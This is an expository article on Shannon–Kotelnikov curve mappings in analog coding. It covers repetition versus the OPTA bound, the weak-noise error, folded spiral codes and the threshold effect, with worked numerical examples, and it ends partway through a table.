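# Shannon–Kotelnikov curve mappings and the threshold effect in analog coding

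## Sending one number over several noisy channel uses

A Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping sends a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or the sound pressure at one instant, through a noisy medium without first turning it into bits. The transmitter converts each value into a short list of real numbers, such as voltages, and sends them. Each number arrives with a random error added, and the receiver estimates the original value from the whole list. The method is named after Claude Shannon in the United States and Vladimir Kotelnikov (also spelled Kotel'nikov) in the Soviet Union, two engineers who described the idea in the late 1940s. In its simplest form, the method assigns every value a point on a curve in a space of two or more dimensions. A longer curve makes the estimate more accurate when the noise is small, but much less accurate once the noise passes a certain level. The same geometry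 appears in accounts of how populations of neurons represent a stimulus and, more recently, of how language models represent the number of characters in a line of text.

### The setting

The transmitter has to send a random number $x$, called the source, which has mean zero and variance $\sigma_x^2$. In each channel use, it sends one real value $z_i$ and the receiver gets $y_i = z_i + n_i$. The noise $n_i$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent from one use to the next. With $N$ channel uses per source number, the values $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the coordinates of a point in $N$ dimensions, and the noise moves that point a random distance in a random direction.

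Some limit on the transmitter is necessary, or the problem disappears: multiply $x$ by a million and the noise no longer matters. Floor and Ramstad (2009), in *Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications*, use the standard one, a cap $P$ on the average power per channel use:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E[z_i^2] \le P .$$

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is $P/\sigma^2$. The mean squared error is $D = E[(x-\hat{x})^2]$, where $\hat{x}$ is the receiver's estimate, and the signal-to-distortion ratio, SDR, is $\sigma_x^2/D$. A receiver that always returned zero would have an SDR of 1, so any improvement above 1 comes from using the channel output.

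Engineers usually quote both ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 100 is 20 dB, a ratio of 10,000 is 40 dB, and doubling a ratio adds about 3 dB. Because the SDR compares squared quantities, a 20 dB increase means the typical error is ten times smaller.

Using the channel $N$ times for each source number is called 1:N bandwidth expansion, a term from radio. The word "bandwidth" fits because, as Shannon (1949) explained in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, $2W$ sample values per second completely determine a signal with no frequencies above $W$ cycles per second. A channel with $N$ times the bandwidth of the source therefore carries $N$ values in the time the source takes to produce one. The mathematics does not depend on frequencies, though, so $N$ parallel wires would work as well.

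### What repetition achieves

The obvious way to use $N$ channel uses is to send the same number $N$ times and average. To spend the full power, the transmitter sends $z_i = a x$ with $a = \sqrt{P}/\sigma_x$. The average of the received values is $ax$ plus a noise term of variance $\sigma^2/N$, and dividing by $a$ turns this into an estimate of $x$ with mean squared error

$$D = \frac{\sigma^2}{N a^2} = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}} .$$

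The receiver can do slightly better by shrinking the estimate towards zero, multiplying it by $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}/(1+N\cdot\mathrm{SNR})$, since a noisy reading overstates the size of $x$ on average. The SDR is then

$$\mathrm{SDR}_{\text{repetition}} = 1 + N\cdot\mathrm{SNR},$$

and if the source is Gaussian, no other treatment of the received values improves on it. At an SNR of 100 (20 dB), one channel use gives an SDR of 101 and two give 201, or about 23 dB. The second channel use has bought 3 dB.

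Unequal weights do not help. If the transmitter sends $z_i = a_i x$, the SDR depends only on the sum of the $a_i^2$, which the power limit fixes, so putting all the power into one of the two uses gives the same 23 dB. Every such linear code places the source values along a straight line, and rotating the line does not change the SDR. Shannon noted that double-sideband radio, which sends each coordinate twice, amounts to drawing a line along the diagonal of a square and practically wastes the second dimension.

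Sending the same number twice wastes much of the second channel use, as a rough calculation shows. Take a source with standard deviation 1 and an SNR of 100. One channel use determines $x$ to within about 0.1. A second copy mostly repeats the same leading digit and reduces the typical error only to 0.07. Suppose instead that the second channel use carried only the remainder, the part of $x$ that the first left uncertain. The remainder has a size of about 0.1, so it could be magnified tenfold to fill the power budget. The receiver would then learn it to within a tenth of its size, and the final error would be about 0.01, for an SDR of 10,000, or 40 dB. However, noise in the first channel use can corrupt the leading part, causing the receiver to add an accurate remainder to the wrong digit. Using coarser steps protects the leading part but loses some of the gain.

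### The bound for any code

Information theory confirms that 40 dB is about the right figure for the most that two channel uses could ever deliver. The argument sets two quantities equal. One is the capacity of the channel, the largest number of bits per channel use that a code can convey with as few errors as desired; for Gaussian noise it is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$. The other is the rate-distortion function of the source, the smallest number of bits per source number that suffices to describe it with mean squared error $D$. For a Gaussian source this is $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma_x^2/D)$, so each further bit divides $D$ by four. No code can squeeze more bits about the source through $N$ channel uses than $N$ times the capacity:

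$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_x^2}{D} \;\le\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{SDR} \le (1+\mathrm{SNR})^N .$$

The right-hand side is OPTA, the optimal performance theoretically attainable. Shannon's paper essentially contains it, as the condition for transmitting a noise-like source over a noisy band with a given mean squared error. At an SNR of 100, each channel use can carry up to 3.33 bits and two can carry 6.66, which gives an SDR of $101^2 = 10{,}201$.

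| Channel uses per source number | Repetition, SNR = 20 dB | OPTA, SNR = 20 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 2 | 23.0 dB | 40.1 dB |
| 3 | 24.8 dB | 60.1 dB |
| 4 | 26.0 dB | 80.2 dB |

$N$ is a multiplier in the repetition formula and an exponent in the OPTA formula. Curve codes try to close, or at least narrow, the 17 dB gap between the two at $N = 2$.

The gap nearly vanishes when the SNR is small, because $(1+\mathrm{SNR})^N$ is then close to $1 + N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$. At an SNR of 0.1 and $N=2$, the two are 1.21 and 1.20, so a more sophisticated code could gain very little. *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) proves more generally that, over a Gaussian channel, the best mappings become linear as the SNR falls, whatever the distribution of the source.

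At $N=1$ there is no gap at any SNR, provided that the source is Gaussian. *Hybrid Digital-Analog Codes for Source-Channel Broadcast of Gaussian Sources over Gaussian Channels* (2011) credits Goblick with the observation that scaling the source to the permitted power, sending it uncoded, and shrinking the received value performs as well as any code of any complexity. According to *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding*, a Gaussian source with Gaussian noise is the only combination for which linear mappings are optimal at more than one SNR. *Optimal Linear Joint Source-Channel Coding with Delay Constraint* (2012) reports that, for lists of Gaussian numbers, linear coding is optimal only when the source and channel can be matched to each other. One source number and two equally noisy channel uses do not match, as the table shows.

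Worked examples often use a source spread uniformly over an interval instead of a Gaussian one, and the bound then changes by a constant. Shannon bracketed the rate of an arbitrary source between two expressions, one using its variance and one using its entropy power, which is the variance of the Gaussian that has the same differential entropy (the continuous counterpart of entropy). A uniform source on an interval of length $L$ has variance $L^2/12$ and entropy power $L^2/(2\pi e)$, so

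$$(1+\mathrm{SNR})^N \;\le\; \mathrm{OPTA}_{\text{uniform}} \;\le\; \frac{\pi e}{6}\,(1+\mathrm{SNR})^N .$$

The factor $\pi e/6$ is about 1.42, or 1.5 dB. For $N=2$ at 20 dB, the uniform source's OPTA therefore lies between 40.1 and 41.6 dB. The upper figure is nearly exact because the errors are this small.

Santhi and Vardy's *Analog Codes on Graphs* gives the same bound as $D \ge 1/\big(2\pi e(1+\mathrm{SNR})^N\big)$ for a source of unit variance, uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. Their derivation sets the source's differential entropy to zero, which is correct only for an interval of length 1. For the source they describe, the least possible $D$ is twelve times larger, so the printed bound holds but is 10.8 dB too low.

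### Why long blocks reach the bound, and what they cost

OPTA is a statement about codes that handle many source numbers together. Shannon's proof of the capacity formula explains why. Over $n$ channel uses the noise is a displacement in $n$ dimensions whose squared length averages $n\sigma^2$. For small $n$ the actual value scatters widely, but the relative scatter is $\sqrt{2/n}$: 100% at two channel uses, 10% at 200, and 1% at 20,000. In a long block the noise almost always has nearly the same length, and each transmitted point sits at the centre of a ball of uncertainty with a sharp edge and a radius of about $\sqrt{n\sigma^2}$. The received points all lie within a larger ball of radius about $\sqrt{n(P+\sigma^2)}$. The number of small balls that could fit into the large one without overlapping is at most the ratio of the volumes,

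$$\left(\frac{P+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{n/2} = (1+\mathrm{SNR})^{n/2},$$

and the base-2 logarithm of this, divided by $n$, is the capacity. Shannon then showed, to his own evident surprise, that a random choice of signal points comes as close to this number as one likes.

The same counting works for the source. A block of $k$ Gaussian source numbers lies in a ball of radius about $\sqrt{k\sigma_x^2}$. If a squared error of $D$ per number is tolerable, one representative block can stand for every block within a distance $\sqrt{kD}$ of it, so about $(\sigma_x^2/D)^{k/2}$ representatives cover the ball. Setting the two counts equal, with $n = Nk$, gives OPTA again.

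A digital system does this in two stages. A source coder replaces the block with the nearest representative and outputs its index as bits, and a channel coder turns the bits into one of the distinguishable signals. By Shannon's separation theorem, engineers can design the stages independently without losing performance. But the theorem's proof assumes unlimited complexity and delay, and Floor and Ramstad begin their case for analog codes with this condition. The transmitter has to collect the whole block before it can choose a signal, and the receiver cannot begin to decode until the last channel use has arrived.

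Shannon noted that no finite code is ideal. As codes approach the ideal, the delays at both the transmitter and the receiver grow without limit, and the system becomes increasingly vulnerable to noise above the level it was designed for. He also compared the ideal with the pulse systems of his day, which work almost without delay, and found that they needed about 8 dB more power over most of the practical range. That comparison concerns error rates in strings of bits, so it does not translate directly into decibels of SDR for a single source number. For random bits sent over a channel that flips some of them, *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) finds separate source and channel coding "vastly suboptimal" up to block lengths of about 100, where sending the bits uncoded is the best possible scheme.

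A code that sends one source number at a time, in $N$ channel uses, cannot average over a block, so OPTA is an upper bound that it may well be unable to reach. *Deterministic Annealing Based Optimization for Zero-Delay Source-Channel Coding in Networks* (2015) uses OPTA with this caveat. Floor and Ramstad have the impression, but do not prove, that no scheme of finite complexity and delay attains OPTA when source and channel differ in dimension. They call the best achievable performance an open question. The 17 dB at $N=2$ is therefore the most that a curve could gain over repetition, and the actual gain is smaller by an amount that OPTA alone does not determine.

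### Kotel'nikov and Shannon

The study of such codes began before the theory of the bound was published. In *The Theory of Optimum Noise Immunity*, Kotel'nikov (1947) investigated how far improved receivers and differently shaped signals of the same power could reduce the effects of radio noise. He set aside suppressing the noise at its source and raising the transmitter's power. The work was his doctoral dissertation. According to his preface, he presented it in Moscow in January 1947, but Nikitov and Nazarov (2025), in *Academician V.A. Kotelnikov's works (1932–1946)*, date the defense to 1946. The Russian book was published in 1956, and R. A. Silverman's English translation in 1959.

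One of the four parts of Kotel'nikov's book deals with sending single numbers, which he calls separate parameter values, such as a temperature or pressure that a telemetering system reports at intervals. Two chapters cover weak noise, which shifts the estimate slightly, and a third covers strong noise, which can cause a large error. He analyzed several systems under both conditions, including pulse-time modulation, frequency modulation, and a scheme for raising noise immunity without using more energy, time or bandwidth. Analyzing that scheme under both conditions makes sense because a gain under weak noise brings some loss under strong noise.

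Nikitov and Nazarov argue that Shannon rediscovered the basic principles of this theory. Kotel'nikov clearly has priority for the sampling theorem, which he had in 1932. His dissertation also includes the rule that the ideal receiver for equally likely signals in white Gaussian noise picks the signal nearest to what arrived. But even Nikitov and Nazarov's review credits him only with first steps on capacity.

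Shannon illustrated the case of a single source number with drawings. The first represents frequency modulation as a line that starts at unit distance along one coordinate axis and follows circular arcs to the second axis and then the third. The line gets longer as coordinates are added, and since noise of a given size covers a smaller share of a longer line, it distorts the message less. But this line stays on the surface of the sphere, and it could be far longer if it wound back and forth through the interior. A second drawing shows a line winding this way inside a square. The error stays small relative to the length of the line until the noise exceeds a critical amplitude. The receiver then can no longer tell which portion of the line the message came from, and the message is badly distorted. Shannon called this the "threshold effect" and held that it must occur in every system that makes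 full use of a wider band.

Shannon gave no formula for the error of such a line. Kotel'nikov's chapters contain a method for finding one, which Floor and Ramstad extended from single numbers to lists of numbers. The joint name was in use by then. The doctoral thesis *On the Design and Analysis of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Joint-Source-Channel Coding* (2007) applies it to codes that use a non-linear curve or function to map a source point directly into the channel space. Floor and Ramstad's definition is wider. It includes any continuous or piecewise continuous map between the two spaces, even a straight line or a map that compresses the source by reducing the number of dimensions. Kotel'nikov dealt with the 1:N case, where the image of the source is a single curve.

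## Stretching the curve to shrink small errors

In the easier of Kotel'nikov's two cases, the noise is weak and the received point stays near the part of the curve that the transmitter used. The size of the error then depends on how far the channel point moves when the source value changes slightly.

### The weak-noise error

Let $\mathbf{s}(x)$ be the point in $N$ dimensions that represents the source value $x$. The derivative $\mathbf{s}'(x)$ points along the curve, and its length $\|\mathbf{s}'(x)\|$ is the speed of the curve when $x is treated as time. *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes* (2013) calls this speed the "stretch". Integrating the stretch over the source interval gives the length of the curve.

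The transmitter sends $\mathbf{s}(x_0)$, and $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{s}(x_0) + \mathbf{n}$ arrives. By Kotel'nikov's rule, now called maximum likelihood (ML) decoding, the receiver picks the point on the curve nearest to $\mathbf{y}$. For most curves no formula gives that point exactly, but if the noise is small, the curve near $x_0$ is almost straight and its tangent can stand in for it:

$$\mathbf{s}(x) \approx \mathbf{s}(x_0) + \mathbf{s}'(x_0)\,(x - x_0).$$

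The decoder then needs the $x$ that minimises $\|\mathbf{n} - \mathbf{s}'(x_0)(x-x_0)\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$\hat{x} - x_0 = \frac{\mathbf{s}'(x_0)\cdot\mathbf{n}}{\|\mathbf{s}'(x_0)\|^2}.$$

In geometric terms, the decoder drops a perpendicular from the received point to the tangent. This leaves only the component of the noise along the tangent, and dividing by the speed converts that distance in channel space into a difference between source values. The component of the noise along any fixed direction is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, so the mean squared error at $x_0$ is $\sigma^2/\|\mathbf{s}'(x_0)\|^2$. Averaging over the source density $f(x)$ gives the weak-noise error:

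$$D_{\text{weak}} = \sigma^2 \int \frac{f(x)}{\|\mathbf{s}'(x)\|^2}\,dx .$$

The number of channel uses does not appear in this formula. The other $N-1$ noise components move the received point perpendicular to the curve, which does no harm as long as they are small. Extra channel uses help only because they give the transmitter room for a faster, and therefore longer, curve.

For a source uniform on $[0,1]$ and a curve of length $L$ traced at constant speed, the speed is $L$ and the mean squared error is $\sigma^2/L^2$. Doubling the length quarters the mean squared error, which raises the SDR by 6 dB. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and $L = 5$, the typical error is 0.02.

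Repetition fits the same formula, as a straight line with speed $a\sqrt{N}$. At an SNR of 100, sending a uniform source twice gives a line $49\sigma$ long. For the weak-noise error to give an SDR of 40 dB, the curve would have to be about $346\sigma$ long, seven times longer, at the same average power. The transmitter cannot keep lengthening the curve at that power, because neighbouring folds eventually come too close together.

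The weak-noise error equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can have. The bound is the reciprocal of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the received values changes with $x$ and is $\|\mathbf{s}'(x)\|^2/\sigma^2$ for this channel. The nearest-point rule therefore achieves the bound when the noise is weak. But the Fisher information depends only on the derivative at $x$, so it does not change when a part of the curve far from $\mathbf{s}(x)$ along its length passes close to it in space.

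### Bending, and the limits of the tangent

Bending a curve without stretching it leaves the weak-noise error as it was. Take a straight segment of length $L$ and wrap it around a circle of radius $r$:

$$\mathbf{s}(x) = r\left(\cos\frac{Lx}{r},\ \sin\frac{Lx}{r}\right), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1 .$$

Its speed is $L$ at any radius, so the formula again gives $\sigma^2/L^2$. Floor and Ramstad compare the map to a rubber sheet: stretching it reduces the error, but bending or cutting it does not. The purpose of bending is to keep a long curve near the origin, where points take little power to transmit.

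The tangent approximates the curve well only where the curve bends gently on the scale of the noise. The curvature $\kappa$ is the rate at which the curve's direction turns per unit of length. Its reciprocal $\rho = 1/\kappa$ is the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a given point. At a short distance $\ell$ along the curve from that point, the gap between the curve and the tangent is about $\kappa\ell^2/2$ (Floor and Ramstad, 2021, *Tools for Analysis of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings*). Noise of size $\sigma$ moves the reading about $\sigma$ along the curve, where the gap is about $\sigma^2/(2\rho)$. If the radius of curvature is $10\sigma$, the gap is about $\sigma/20$.

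A circle shows what this does to the error. Split the noise into a part $n_\parallel$ along the tangent and a part $n_\perp$ pointing outwards from the centre. The decoded point is then off by an angle whose tangent is $n_\parallel/(\rho + n_\perp)$. Expanding the mean square of this angle for small noise gives

$$D(x_0) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\|\mathbf{s}'(x_0)\|^2}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

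Sideways noise now affects the error, because a push towards the centre makes the same $n_\parallel$ correspond to a larger angle. Floor and Ramstad get a correction of the same form but a quarter of the size, $\sigma^2/(4\rho^2)$. They treat the straight-line distance between the sent and decoded points as Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, which is not quite true on a circle. Even the larger correction is small for any reasonable curve. It adds about 1% to the error at $\rho = 10\sigma$ and about 4% at $\rho = 5\sigma$.

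The expansion is useless once $\rho$ is comparable with $\sigma$, because the noise can then push the received point past the centre of the circle, and the nearest point on the curve may be on the opposite side. Refining the tangent formula cannot account for such an error.

According to Floor and Ramstad, the tangent approximates the curve well when the noise approaches zero, when the map is made of straight pieces, or when the curve's maximum curvature is small. They also note that numerical optimization produces curves that bend less as the SNR falls, as one would expect from the correction term.

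The ends of the curve are a minor exception. A decoder that returns only values in the source's range, $[0,1]$, can err only inwards at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the mean squared error there is half the usual value. This affects only a fraction of the source values, of the order of $\sigma/L$.

### Where to spend the length

Constant speed treats all source values alike. If some values are more common than others, the transmitter can do better by running the curve faster through the common ones, at the price of larger errors on the rare ones. Write $v(x)$ for the speed and fix the total length $L$. The problem is to minimise

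$$\int \frac{f(x)}{v(x)^2}\,dx \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int v(x)\,dx = L .$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the length, one can choose the speed at each $x$ separately by minimising $f/v^2 + \lambda v$. The derivative vanishes when $2f/v^3 = \lambda$, so

$$v(x) \propto f(x)^{1/3}, \qquad D_{\text{weak}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{L^2}\left(\int f(x)^{1/3}dx\right)^{3}.$$

Since $1/v^2$ is convex in $v$, this is the minimum. For a uniform source on $[0,1]$, the integral is 1 and constant speed is best.

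The cube root makes the optimal speed vary much less than the density. Suppose that 90% of the source values fall in the lower half of $[0,1]$ and 10% in the upper half, spread evenly within each. The density is nine times as high in the lower half, but the optimal speed is only about 2.1 times as high. Using the optimal speeds reduces the error by 27% compared with constant speed. Making the speed proportional to the density itself would raise the error to 2.8 times that of constant speed, with almost all of it coming from the rare values. The same cube-root rule applies to fine quantizers, which round a number to one of many levels, because their squared error is also inversely proportional to the square of the local density of levels.

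A Gaussian source has no largest value, so a curve of finite length cannot cover it at constant speed. Cutting the source off at four standard deviations and using constant speed in between gives an error of $64\,\sigma_x^2\sigma^2/L^2$. The cube-root rule covers the whole line and gives $6\sqrt3\,\pi\,\sigma_x^2\sigma^2/L^2$, or about $33\,\sigma_x^2\sigma^2/L^2$, which is half as much. An earlier version of Floor and Ramstad's paper, drawing on a calculation in a 1968 textbook by Sakrison, describes the best profile for a Gaussian source as "compander-like". A compander is an audio circuit that amplifies quiet sounds more than loud ones before transmission, and the cube-root profile likewise favours values near the mean. (Language models also space character counts unevenly along their curves.)

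### A power limit instead of a length limit

The channel limits average power, though, and curve length is only a convenient substitute for it. Sending a point takes power proportional to its squared distance from the origin, so the power needed for extra speed depends on how the curve is arranged in space.

Suppose a symmetric source has mean zero, which the curve maps to the origin, and the two halves of the curve run outwards from there. Raising the speed at some positive $x$ pushes every point beyond $x$ further along the curve, so all those points need more power.

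On a straight line, the power of a point grows with the square of its distance $\ell$ along the curve. For a Gaussian source at constant speed, the price of a little extra speed at $x$ is proportional to

$$\int_x^\infty t f(t)\,dt = \sigma_x^2 f(x).$$

The benefit is also proportional to $f(x)$, so the density cancels and constant speed is best for a Gaussian source on a line. This agrees with the fact that uncoded transmission is optimal over a single channel use.

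An Archimedean spiral, whose neighbouring turns stay a fixed distance apart, has a different price. The length of spiral needed to fill a disc is proportional to the disc's area, so the power of a point grows roughly in proportion to $\ell$, not $\ell^2$. Floor and Ramstad's expression for the power of a Gaussian source on such a spiral accordingly contains the speed and the standard deviation to the first power. Extra speed at $x$ now costs an amount proportional to the probability that the source exceeds $x$, and the Lagrange argument gives

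$$v(x) \propto \left(\frac{f(x)}{\Pr(X > x)}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad x > 0,$$

with the mirror image for negative values. For a Gaussian source this ratio rises with $x$: values far from the mean are rare, but so few values lie beyond them that stretching the curve there is cheap. The best speed therefore increases outwards, the reverse of what a length limit requires.

| Distance of $x$ from the mean, in standard deviations | Best speed, fixed length | Best speed, fixed power, straight line | Best speed, fixed power, spiral |
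|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The speeds are relative to the speed at the mean. The calculation for the spiral holds the spacing of the turns fixed and counts only weak-noise error. At equal power, the rising profile lowers the error by about 3% compared with constant speed, so a designer loses very little by using constant speed on a spiral, as Floor and Ramstad do in their examples.

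### Several source numbers at once

Floor and Ramstad extend the calculation from one source number to a list of $M$ numbers sent in $N > M$ channel uses. The curve becomes a surface $\mathbf{S}(\mathbf{x})$ with $M$ dimensions, and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart. The derivatives form an $N \times M$ matrix $J$, whose column $i$ shows how the channel point moves when only $x_i$ changes. Projecting the noise on the tangent plane gives the error

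$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}_0 = G^{-1}J^{T}\mathbf{n}, \qquad G = J^{T}J,$$

with covariance matrix $\sigma^2 G^{-1}$. The matrix $G$ is the metric tensor of the surface. Its diagonal entry $g_{ii}$ is the squared speed in the direction of $x_i$, and an off-diagonal entry $g_{ij}$ is zero when the directions for $x_i$ and $x_j$ are perpendicular.

Proposition 1 in their paper gives the smallest weak-noise error per source number as

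$$D_{\text{weak}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\int \sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{g_{ii}(\mathbf{x})}\,f(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x},$$

which a map attains when $G$ is diagonal. The word "smallest" makes sense only with the speeds held fixed, since raising the speeds always lowers the error further. With $M=1$, $G$ is the single number $\|\mathbf{s}'(x)\|^2$ and the formula for a curve returns.

With two source numbers, perpendicular directions are best. If changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ move the channel point in nearly the same direction, the receiver can measure the movement accurately and still not know which number caused it. If both speeds are $v$ and the angle between the directions is $\varphi$, the error in each number is $\sigma^2/(v^2\sin^2\varphi)$. This error is a third larger at 60 degrees than at a right angle, and four times as large at 30 degrees.

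If the directions are perpendicular and every speed equals the same constant $v$, the error is $\sigma^2/v^2$ for every source vector. Floor and Ramstad call such a map shape preserving. Corollary 1 in the March 2022 version of their paper sets $g_{ii} = \alpha$ and gives the error as $\sigma^2/\alpha^2$. But $g_{ii}$ is a squared speed, so that error is correct only if $g_{ii} = \alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the speed.

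Constant speeds simplify the analysis, but Floor and Ramstad caution that a shape-preserving map is not optimal in general. In *Weak-Noise Modulation-Estimation of Vector Parameters*, Merhav (2019) extended a weak-noise analysis from one parameter to several, for power-limited signals over a Gaussian channel, and found that the extension was not trivial.

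## Folding the curve and the jump to another fold

How far a curve can be lengthened depends on the power budget. With two channel uses per source number, the curve lies in a plane, and the average power per channel use is half the mean squared distance of the transmitted points from the origin.

### Why a long curve has to fold

The power budget limits a straight line to a short length. If a uniform source runs along a line of length $L$ centred on the origin, the mean squared distance from the origin is $L^2/12$. A budget of $1/2$, as in the example below, allows a length of $\sqrt6$, about 2.45. That line is the repetition code. A longer curve with the same power has to turn back and pass through the same region several times.

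An area calculation shows how close together the folds must come. If neighbouring folds stay a distance $\Delta$ apart, a strip of width $\Delta$ centred on the curve covers an area of about $L\Delta$ without overlapping itself. A curve that fills a disc of radius $R$ therefore has length

$$L \approx \frac{\pi R^2}{\Delta},$$

and doubling the length halves the fold spacing. (With three or more channel uses there is more room, and the spacing shrinks more slowly.)

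On a folded curve, noise perpendicular to the curve is harmless while it is small, but larger noise can carry the received point past the midline between two folds. The nearest point on the curve then lies on the wrong fold, and the ML decoder returns the source value for that point. This mistake is called an anomalous error. Although the two folds are neighbours in the channel plane, their source values can differ by half the range of the source or more. A straight line has no other fold, so the error grows gradually however strong the noise becomes.

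### The probability and the cost of a jump

Suppose that the transmitter sends $\mathbf{s}(x_0)$ and that the nearest point on a neighbouring fold is $\mathbf{s}(x_1)$, a distance $\Delta$ away. The received point is closer to $\mathbf{s}(x_1)$ when the noise component pointing from the first point to the second exceeds $\Delta/2$. That component is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, so the probability is $Q(\Delta/2\sigma)$, where

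$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_t^\infty e^{-u^2/2}\,du$$

is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. The function falls very fast: $Q(2)$ is about 0.023, $Q(3)$ about 0.0013, $Q(4)$ about $3.2\times10^{-5}$ and $Q(5)$ about $2.9\times10^{-7}$.

Abou Saleh (2011), in *Source-Channel Mappings with Applications to Compressed Sensing*, writes the same probability with the error function. Floor and Ramstad's general definition uses the length of the perpendicular noise component and so ignores its sign. In a plane it gives $2Q(\Delta/2\sigma)$, the probability of a jump to either side. This is correct for a point midway between two folds, but where the curve has a neighbour on only one side, it also counts jumps to the side with no fold.

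The anomalous error is the probability of each jump multiplied by the squared source distance that the jump covers, averaged over the source. Adding it to the weak-noise error gives

$$D \approx \sigma^2\int \frac{f(x)}{\|\mathbf{s}'(x)\|^2}\,dx \;+\; \int f(x)\sum_j Q\!\left(\frac{d_j(x)}{2\sigma}\right)(x-x_j)^2\,dx .$$

The sum runs over the folds neighbouring $\mathbf{s}(x)$, $d_j(x)$ is the distance to the nearest point on fold $j$, and $x_j$ is the source value at that point. The formula leaves out jumps across several folds. Floor and Ramstad also exclude these jumps, and they limit their definition to noise levels near the one that suits the code.

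The weak-noise error is proportional to the noise power, so an extra 1 dB of noise raises it by 26%. But when the folds are $8\sigma$ apart, the same 1 dB makes jumps almost six times as frequent.

### A spiral worked through

In polar coordinates, the Archimedean spiral $r = \Delta\theta/2\pi$ moves outwards by $\Delta$ with each full turn. With $\Delta = 0.4$, it reaches the edge of a disc of radius 1 after two and a half turns. The area formula estimates its length as $\pi/0.4 \approx 7.85$; the exact arc length is 7.98.

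The source is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the transmitter maps it to the spiral at constant speed, so $x$ is the fraction of the length between the centre and the transmitted point. The part of the spiral inside radius $r$ has length of about $\pi r^2/\Delta$, and dividing by the total length $\pi/\Delta$ gives

$$x \approx r^2 .$$

The mean squared radius is therefore the mean of $x$, which is $1/2$, and the power per channel use is $P = 1/4$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the SNR is $0.25/0.0025 = 100$, or 20 dB. The source variance is $1/12$.

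The weak-noise mean squared error is $\sigma^2/L^2 = 0.0025/61.7 = 4.05\times10^{-5}$, so a typical error in $x$ is 0.006. Without jumps, the SDR would be 33.1 dB.

A jump moves the reading one turn outwards or inwards. An outward jump from radius $r$ lands at $r + 0.4$ and changes $x$ from $r^2$ to $(r+0.4)^2$, an increase of $0.8r + 0.16$. An inward jump lowers $x$ by $0.8r - 0.16$. If the transmitter sends $x = 0.64$, which lies at radius 0.8, an inward jump makes the decoder return 0.16.

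Not every point can jump both ways. An outer neighbour exists only where $r$ is below 0.6, which covers 36% of the source values, and an inner neighbour exists only where $r$ is above 0.4, which covers 84%. Averaging the squared change over the whole source, with zero wherever the neighbour is missing, gives

$$\int_0^{0.36}(0.8\sqrt{x}+0.16)^2dx + \int_{0.16}^{1}(0.8\sqrt{x}-0.16)^2dx = 0.088 + 0.174 = 0.261 .$$

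The anomalous error is this number multiplied by $Q(\Delta/2\sigma)$. The half spacing $\Delta/2$ is 0.2, which is $4\sigma$ at the lower noise level of $\sigma = 0.05$ and $2\sigma$ when $\sigma$ doubles to 0.1.

| | $\sigma = 0.05$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 20.0 dB | 14.0 dB |
| Weak-noise error | $4.1\times10^{-5}$ | $1.6\times10^{-4}$ |
| $Q(\Delta/2\sigma)$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.023 |
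| Anomalous error | $0.8\times10^{-5}$ | $5.9\times10^{-3}$ |
| Total error | $4.9\times10^{-5}$ | $6.1\times10^{-3}$ |
| SDR of the spiral | 32.3 dB | 11.4 dB |
| SDR of repetition | 23.0 dB | 17.1 dB |

When the noise power rises fourfold, the error rises 125-fold, and the spiral goes from 9 dB better than repetition to almost 6 dB worse. At the lower noise level, only about one transmission in 26,000 ends in a jump, but jumps contribute a sixth of the total error because a typical jump is about 70 times larger than a typical weak-noise error. At the higher level, one transmission in 37 ends in a jump, and those transmissions account for 97% of the error.

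Published calculations for spirals give every point two neighbours, which simplifies the algebra but overstates the distortion on a spiral with so few turns. With that assumption, the factor 0.261 becomes $4\Delta^2 + 2\Delta^4 = 0.69$, the two SDRs fall to 31.3 and 7.2 dB, and the error rises about 250-fold from the first case to the second. Most of the difference comes from the outer part of the spiral, where 64% of the source values have no neighbour farther out to jump to.

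The remaining approximations matter less. Using the exact length would lower the weak-noise error by 3%. The midline between two turns is curved, which makes outward jumps somewhat more likely than $Q(\Delta/2\sigma)$ and inward jumps somewhat less likely, but in this example the two corrections nearly cancel. Near the centre, the spacing is irregular and points on opposite sides of the origin can be closer than $\Delta$, but jumps there cover only small source distances because all the values inside radius 0.4 lie between 0 and 0.16.

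### How the threshold moves with the spacing

Winding the spiral twice as tightly, with $\Delta = 0.2$, doubles its length to 15.7 and leaves the power unchanged, because $x = r^2$ still holds. The average squared jump shrinks to 0.105, since one turn is now a smaller part of the whole curve. The same formulas then give the following SDRs:

| $\sigma$ | SNR | Repetition | Spiral, $\Delta = 0.4$ | Spiral, $\Delta = 0.2$ |
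|---|---|---|---|---|
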